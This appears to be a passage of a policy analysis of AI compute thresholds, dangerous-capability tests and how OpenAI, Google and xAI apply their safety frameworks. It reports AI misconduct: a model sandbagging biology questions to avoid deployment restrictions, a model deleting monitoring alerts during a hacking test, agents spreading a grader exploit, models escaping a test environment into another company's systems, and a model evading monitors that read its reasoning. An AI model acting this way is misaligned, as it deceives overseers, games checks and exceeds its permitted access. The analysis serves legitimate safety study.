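A developer can also use less compute in training and more each time someone uses the model, for example by having it produce many attempts and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, they found that using 100,000 to a million times more per answer could make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. These estimates are rough because they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure this trade-off.

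At the low end of that range, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶. None of the thresholds counts compute used at this stage.

Whether this matters depends on how many answers someone needs. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, a more elaborate one would cost between one and ten dollars. A company serving hundreds of millions of people could hardly afford that for every question, so it has a strong commercial reason to do the training instead. Someone planning a single cyberattack might need only a few hundred good answers and could easily pay. The method therefore suits rare, harmful uses better than ordinary business, which is a problem for laws meant to prevent catastrophes.

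Distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", also saves compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Epoch points out that rules usually count only the compute used to train the student, although most of what the student learns depends on the teacher's training.

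As first signed, New York's RAISE Act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 version dropped that clause. Under the current wording, a developer could argue that a student is a new model, not a modification of its teacher, and that only the student's own training counts. The change gave companies one definition to follow in two states, but it removed the only part of any of these laws written specifically for distillation.

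Finally, the software around a model affects what it can do. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by connecting it to files and outside programs. Neither improvement required more training, so a compute threshold would miss both, just as the postal workers' clause about new equipment missed the phantom codes.

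### How many models a threshold covers

At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and no known model exceeded 10²⁶. By April 2025, about 30 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 known models exceeded 10²⁶.

Kumar and Manning forecast how these numbers would grow. They projected the total compute the world would use for AI, using a typical growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest.

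| Threshold | Forecast | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | New models each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The forecast depends on a database that includes only notable models, such as those widely cited or expensive to train, so the true numbers could be higher. The number covered by the EU's rules could be lower, because the rules don't apply to models released only in China, for instance, and may not apply to specialised image and video generators. Crowell & Moring, citing unnamed analysts, report a forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, which is broadly in line with Kumar and Manning.

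If the median estimate is right, the number of models above the EU's threshold will grow more than fivefold between April 2025 and the end of 2028, to 165. The Commission meant the threshold to capture "the most advanced models", but most of the 165 will no longer be among them. The threshold can therefore cover old, large models that have fallen far behind while missing new, efficient ones that have overtaken them.

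The relative threshold in the last row would keep regulators' workload steady, but it would also release models from the rules while their abilities and potential for misuse stayed the same. If the largest runs grow four- or fivefold a year, a record-setting model falls outside the factor of ten after about a year and a half.

It would also be hard to comply with, because whether a company's model was covered would depend on how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret. SB 53's criteria for updating its definition of a frontier model seem to weigh against such a rule. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027 and each year after. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can check, both of which are easier with a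 fixed number.

In California, only the legislature can act on those recommendations. The European Commission can change its threshold itself by adopting a delegated act, as Freshfields explains.

### Ordinary progress and deliberate avoidance

The United States limited exports of powerful computers by how many millions of theoretical operations a second (MTOPS) they could perform. The government raised the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 85,000 in 2000, a 436-fold increase, or roughly a doubling every year. Computer makers built faster machines because customers wanted them, not to get round the rule. If the largest AI training runs continue to grow four- or fivefold a year, a threshold that kept pace with them would have to rise 436-fold in about four years instead of nine.

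Nvidia's A800 chip was a clear case of gaming a threshold. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that were both very fast at calculation and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia only had to avoid one of these conditions, so it cut the A100's data rate from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, left its calculating speed alone, and sold the result as the A800. It did much the same to the newer H100 to make the H800. A year after the first restrictions, the government dropped the condition about data exchange, which brought both chips under the rule. By then DeepSeek had been able to get H800s, which it used to train V3.

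One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the company would have done the same thing without the rule. It would still have chosen a faster computer, but not a slower connection between chips, because that makes the product worse for every buyer and helps only in meeting the export limit.

The test is much harder to apply to a small training run. Compute is expensive, so a company that uses less of it may just be saving money. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers might avoid the threshold. In one of their examples, a developer with a model just below the threshold keeps improving it through fine-tuning instead of training a larger one from scratch. Biden's order left it unclear whether regulators could add the fine-tuning compute to the original training compute, which California's law now requires.

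Economists look for this behaviour in tax records by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below a higher tax bracket. Regulators could look for a similar cluster of models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. With only a few dozen models and often rough compute estimates, outsiders would probably miss a small cluster. The Commission is better placed to spot avoidance because a developer may have to notify it before training ends if the model is likely to exceed the threshold. A company that gave notice and then stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would attract attention.

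The incentive also varies between companies. New York's largest penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A leading company would have little reason to hold back its best model to avoid publishing a safety framework, especially since most leading companies already publish one. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law. A smaller company close to the EU's threshold has more to gain from staying below it, because the EU's duties are heavier and its fines much larger.

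### A first filter

Dean Ball argued against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). His main point was that AI developers already want to use less compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so, which speeds up the change that makes the threshold obsolete. He contrasted developers with banks, which American law regulates more strictly above a certain size. This distorts banks' behaviour, but they generally still want to grow.

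Ball thought this left governments with two bad options. They could keep raising the threshold so that it covered only the largest companies, which already test their models, but it would then miss smaller companies that would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. Or they could leave the threshold where it was and end up regulating much of the industry. He preferred to adapt existing law and develop voluntary technical standards, although he would have accepted a duty to report the very largest training runs.

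Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published later that year, replied that critics had mistaken the thresholds' purpose. It argued that regulators should use compute to choose which models to test, then use the test results to decide what happens next. Compute doesn't measure harm, and nobody should ban a model because of how much compute went into it. Without some filter, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests, nearly all of which would find nothing. The article also argued that the obvious alternatives are worse, since the number of users, for example, is known only after release. It accepted that compute thresholds do little about problems such as sexual deepfakes or racial bias, and that models like o1 might fall below them. To address the second problem, it suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model.

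The measurements support parts of both arguments. Ball was right that efficiency would erode the thresholds, as DeepSeek's figures show. He seems to have overestimated the burden of leaving them unchanged, at least in the United States, where the most demanding duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Transformer's argument depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models that take the most compute. That is plausible, and Epoch also expects the most advanced abilities to keep coming from the developers who spend the most. But the argument doesn't cover models that reach the same abilities with less compute a year or two later, a question Transformer explicitly left aside.

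Doctors use filters in a similar way when they screen for a disease. A good screening test rarely misses a sick patient, and it can flag many healthy ones because a more accurate test will rule them out afterwards. By that standard, 10²⁵ is a better filter than 10²⁶, since it misses fewer capable models and a false alarm leads only to another round of testing. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model that the threshold misses, whereas the three American states do not review models below the threshold any further.

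Transformer proposed testing each new generation of models and raising the threshold if nothing dangerous turned up. This is reasonable while the results are clean, because smaller models are unlikely to have an ability that the largest ones lack. But once a large model fails, the threshold should start to fall, because other developers will be able to reach the same ability with less compute each year. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP proved dangerous, a threshold meant to catch its equivalents would have to drop to 10²⁵ about two and a half years later, even at the slower estimate of efficiency gains. California's yearly review is set up to do the opposite, since SB 53 directs the department to keep the definition at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

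## What tests of dangerous capabilities measure

A capability threshold is closer to the harm than a compute threshold, but applying one still relies on indirect measurement. Companies cannot let a novice try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, so they give the model questions or exercises that call for some of the same skills. Someone then has to judge how much the model's answers would help a person in a laboratory, and whether that person could go on to make a weapon.

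### Biology questions

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The company has much stronger models now, but the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, explains in some detail what its tests leave out.

One of its four biology tests has 350 questions from the research organisation SecureBio about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert in the field scored 22.1%, and every model in the comparison did better. Another has 108 questions about published laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Each question introduces a serious error into a protocol and describes the result, and the test-taker must explain how to fix the procedure. The median score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%, and no model reached it.

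The same models therefore scored higher than the experts on one kind of troubleshooting and lower on another. This may be partly because the virology questions were so hard that the median expert got fewer than a quarter of them right. A model that scored 40% on both tests would be well ahead of the median expert on the virology test and slightly behind on the other.

The choice of expert baseline also matters. On the protocol test, the experts' consensus baseline was 54%, much higher than the median. For a third test, about procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories, OpenAI set an indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. Only two or three of the 12 can have scored higher, so recruiting a few different experts could have moved the threshold.

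Models sometimes refuse to answer questions about dangerous biology, which lowers their scores. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, since a model that refuses may well be able to answer. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't help if a model gives wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A new machine in a labour dispute can't deliberately affect whether the technological-change clause applies, although an employer might.

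Despite the mixed scores, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology, as it had other models in the GPT-5 series. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards at that level.

### Novices in a laboratory

Answering these questions requires no laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people do the physical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

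The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They practised measuring small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a laboratory virus that makes cells glow green, and measured RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

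The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

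The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if the models made no difference. Only the last row is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group.

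So few people finished the central tasks that the trial couldn't detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two-thirds of the time. The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success in the central sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35.

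If 1,000 novices attempted those tasks and 66 succeeded without AI, the central estimate is that about 87 would succeed with it, with a range of roughly 46 to 155. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model could *significantly* help people with basic technical training. Even if the true figure were 87, someone would have to decide whether 21 more successes in 1,000 attempts was significant, much as the labour boards had to decide how many layoffs counted as significant.

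The trial was in some ways easier than making a weapon, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But it may also have understated what AI could do, since someone more skilled at using the models might have got more out of them. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

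Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their scores on biology tests, including one on virology, and concluded that such scores may overestimate how much a model helps in practice. That seems right for novices in mid-2025, although the trial was too small to show that the help was negligible. They warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill at using them would improve. By the time they published, on 18 February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. A trial like this measures something much nearer to the harm than a set of questions does, but a company that releases a new model every few months can't easily wait for the results.

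### Three tests of hacking

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required the ability to find advanced flaws, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid detection. It uses one test for each ability.

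| Test | What the model does | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | What the test leaves out, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Solves professional-level hacking puzzles by finding a hidden piece of data | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Planning a realistic campaign, deceiving people, adapting to an opponent |
| CVE-Bench | Finds and exploits known kinds of flaw in real web applications | 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex | Flaws outside web applications, such as those in operating systems |
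| Cyber Range | Carries out a whole attack on an imitation network | 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex | Active defenders, and the clutter of a network that people really use |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient for the "High" level because of the gaps listed in the last column. The company therefore said that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out, and classified it as "High" as a precaution. Critics disputed which safeguards this classification required.

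Many unions lost their cases when they couldn't prove that a change met every condition in the clause. OpenAI instead treated the doubt as a reason for protection, but only after the model had passed every test.

That joint test could miss a model that meets the threshold. A model can meet the threshold in either of two ways, so one that was extremely good at finding flaws in operating systems would qualify even if it couldn't run a whole attack. The same model might fail Cyber Range, and OpenAI would then place it below the threshold. OpenAI defends the test on the grounds that past attacks needed all three skills. But people carried out those attacks, and people who already had two of the skills might need only the third from a model.

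The margin between passing and failing can also be small. OpenAI had found GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough, and it uses CVE-Bench to test consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between the two models' scores, 87% and 90%, is about three of 102 attempts. If the pass mark lay between those scores, chance could easily have decided which model passed. The improvement on Cyber Range was much larger and is better evidence that the newer model was more capable.

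Another test of the same skill produced a very different result. Irregular, an outside security company, used CyScenarioBench to test whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. Requiring a pass on this test as well would have ruled out the "High" level.

Scoring also depends on what the designers expected. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to break into a machine without setting off too many alerts. It set off too many, but then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and took the data. OpenAI called this realistic but fixed the weakness because it was unintended. The model failed after the fix, and the published table records that failure, although a real attacker would have got away with the data the first time.

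These tests also run before release and for a limited time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff access to a model trained to work alone on long tasks, and found failures that its earlier tests had missed. It suspended access and built new tests from those failures. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. The difficulty may be growing. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

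### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of the tests above examine one model working alone. But companies increasingly run models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and many agents may work together.

Cheating can spread through such a group. According to the technology site tbreak's summary of *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, 100 agents doing mathematics research had properly solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the program that graded their proofs. The method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and the group cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, such as by checking the fake proofs or warning others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

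The mathematics case was about cheating, so applying it to capability thresholds is an inference. If an agent seldom cheats until it sees another succeed, a developer who tests it alone might reasonably conclude that the problem is minor. As an invented example, suppose that each agent has a 1% chance of cheating on a task when it works alone. The chance that at least one agent in a team of 100 cheats is

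1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%, assuming that the agents act independently until then. Once a cheat succeeds, its teammates may copy it. The single-agent test would be accurate about the agent and still say little about the team.

Another incident is harder to interpret. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents picked up unwanted behaviour from a message board, but they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. A test of a single agent might have revealed that tendency.

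Cheating on a task is also far less serious than a catastrophe, and it is more a habit than an ability, so capability thresholds were not meant to cover it. If agents passed on something worse, such as a way to switch off monitoring, that would matter for these thresholds. Developers could test for part of this at little expense by showing a single agent a record of a teammate's successful cheat and watching what it does next.

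### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed perplexity as a more general measure that doesn't require a separate test for each danger. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. During pre-training, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

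OpenAI published an average loss, also called log-perplexity, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the model with the lowest loss. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so the figures don't directly show how well a model predicts text about viruses.

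Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each company show it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure, and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

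The proposal lacks several parts of a working trigger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is a little harsh, since the proposal is presented as a starting point.

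One advantage of perplexity over compute is that a limit based on loss would register progress that a compute threshold misses. When a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model, the loss can fall even though the compute stays the same. A staff member of METR, which tests AI models, made a similar point in a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

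But perplexity covers only pre-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Figures from his reply, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much this can matter.

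| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. o1's reasoning training would have added at least some compute to a compute total, but o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o. thezvi observed that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

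Kaplan's second objection was that developers can change the number by choosing how to train the model and format the test. Loss per token, for example, depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% to each of two correct tokens in a row, for a loss of 0.69 per token. Another model that treats the same text as a single token and gives it 25% makes an equally good prediction, but its loss is 1.39 per token. Measuring loss per character would remove that difference, but a developer could still stay within a limit by choosing test text that its model predicts badly. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' figures fell but not the figures themselves.

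The third drawback is that a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought could be more dangerous. This resembles Ball's complaint that compute thresholds encourage developers to find ways to use less compute.

According to oaoage, Kaplan preferred several measures, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rule based on them would have to say how they combine. If a company had to stop only when every measure crossed its threshold, it could keep developing a model that was very good at evading monitoring, as long as AI research hadn't sped up enough. If crossing one threshold were sufficient, the company would have to stop developing that model, but so would a company whose models had made research much faster and were still easy to monitor.

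## How AI companies have applied and rewritten their own thresholds

As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity when it released the model in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developers' intentions. It argued that OpenAI's own rules required those safeguards for a "High" rating. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of steps without human direction.

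### One clause and two readings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's thresholds in a table, with the associated risk and safeguards for each. For "High" cybersecurity, one of the four safeguards requires protection "against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale inside the company. According to the risk column, a model able to get round OpenAI's technical restrictions could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to track all other risks. Neither the threshold nor the misalignment safeguard mentions long-range autonomy.

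The critics thought that reaching the threshold triggered every safeguard in the column. The safeguards on security, misuse and cyberdefence apply whether or not the model is autonomous, so it would be odd to add an autonomy condition only to the fourth. OpenAI thought that each safeguard addressed a particular risk, and that the fourth addressed the risk that depends on autonomy. The column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", gives OpenAI's reading some support.

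Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI. It proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and is also "High" in any of the dangers the company tracks. If the cybersecurity clause also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little to this proposal. The usual assumption that drafters don't waste words therefore favours reading the clause's conditions separately, although it favoured a joint reading when the Canada Post arbitrators faced the same question. The argument is not conclusive, because OpenAI described the report only as a "potential response".

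In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended joint meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

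The ambiguity predates February, however. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted when the framework came out in April 2025, said that "High" cybersecurity would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and added in a footnote that the safeguards might also require long-range autonomy. The commentator considered OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, so this was not a sympathetic reading.

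The Canada Post arbitrators disagreed with one another, but none worked for the post office. No such outsider chose between OpenAI's reading and its critics' before the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group and makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Courts often rule against the side that drafted a truly ambiguous contract, which here would have been OpenAI.

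California's SB 53 could provide an outside decision, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. In February, the state attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, concluded that OpenAI had broken the law, but doubted that a fine in the millions would have delayed the release by even a day. He also pointed out that the law penalises a company for making a good commitment and for being honest about not meeting it.

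### Who bears the cost of not knowing

OpenAI handled its uncertainty about cybersecurity and about autonomy in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out a "High" level of hacking ability, so it assumed the model had it. It also had no robust test of long-range autonomy, but it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement and assumed the model lacked that ability. thezvi argued that OpenAI should have treated both doubts the same way, and that the safeguards would then have been necessary even on OpenAI's own reading.

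The framework's definitions strengthen his argument. One of the two ways a model can reach "High" in cybersecurity is by automating whole attacks. The framework defines long-range autonomy as carrying out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause a "High" threat, and its example is a cyberattack. A model that can automate whole attacks therefore probably has long-range autonomy, unless the attack also requires tricking people. OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out that its model could automate whole attacks.

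The evidence about the model was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours working on difficult hacking tasks, and OpenAI wrote that its own tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios.

Under the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have released the model by establishing a "lack of autonomous capability", which is one way to meet the misalignment standard in its framework. But OpenAI had no reliable way to prove that the model lacked autonomy. Under OpenAI's own reading, this gap in its testing allowed it to release the model.

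Anthropic had already treated uncertainty as a reason for protection in May 2025, when it applied its stronger safeguards before establishing that a model needed them. This approach partly makes up for poor tests, but a company has to apply it to every condition in the trigger. If all the conditions must be met, assuming that one uncertain condition is met makes no difference when the company assumes that another isn't.

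### From "High" to "Critical"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Critics asked whether those models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that OpenAI didn't answer directly and promised a technical report after a review.

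A model can reach "Critical" in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the July models qualified on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the ones they used. That phrase applies only to the first route, but the second also has vague terms, such as "novel" and "hardened".

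The incident also revived the February dispute. The models reportedly worked alone for days, so both conditions OpenAI had insisted on now seemed to be met, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

OpenAI then moved quickly on a different model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra was "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and called Astra the first model to receive it, so OpenAI had not given it to the models in the Hugging Face incident. Astra went on general release two days later.

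For a "Critical" model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the July incident, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether this amounted to a halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" its safeguards, and nobody outside the company could check that against a published standard. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became "Critical", but on 18 August 2026 it still described the update as future work, and it then judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

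Even so, the rating had substantial effects. OpenAI had not previously monitored every training and test run in which models could use tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all tests with tools and all runs with tools in a major type of training. For Astra, it monitors all use with tools. It estimated that the monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that models like Astra must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. The new safeguards cover misaligned actions during internal development as well as after release, so the distinction OpenAI drew in February matters much less for these models.

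The evidence that the safeguards work is encouraging but incomplete. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. A model capable enough to need stricter monitoring may therefore also be able to evade it.

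### Whether the rule covers this model

A company can also avoid a trigger by arguing that the rule doesn't cover the model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives two examples, based on the Midas Project's tracking. The group campaigns for stronger rules, so its choice of cases is not neutral.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations still applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers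 that Deep Think had been running on that newer model all along.

Even if Google's first answer was correct, the promise still seems to apply, because it depends on how much performance improves, not on whether the underlying model is new. Google in effect added a requirement that the model be new.

xAI's framework had a numerical limit. The company said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control may be greater with such models, since they often act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. This looks like an attempt to get just under the limit, but one score can't establish that. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could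 easily move a result near 50% by a point or two.

Because the limit was a number, it was easy to see that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it. xAI still disputed which models the limit covered, just as people can argue about which employees to count toward a numerical layoff threshold.

### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI's original framework had thresholds for persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The April 2025 version removed them. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets all of five criteria:

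- there is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm
- tests can measure it
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- the harm wasn't possible with the tools of about 2021
- people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly remedy it

This is another joint test, and it applies before any model has been tested. The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and can still be remedied, however large they become, and political manipulation could easily be one of them. Peirce had the same complaint about how arbitrators treated gradual technological change. The third criterion also sets a much higher threshold than SB 53's 50 casualties or $1 billion.

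OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet the criteria and that many of the problems needed a society-wide solution. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations. Those measures may suit the problem better than a threshold would. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the removal, despite some concern about models that manipulate or deceive. But a ban on certain uses doesn't require the company to find out before release how persuasive a model is.

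Google DeepMind did the opposite in the same year, adding harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies build similar products, so their disagreement probably stems more from different ideas about what a threshold is for than from different facts about the danger.

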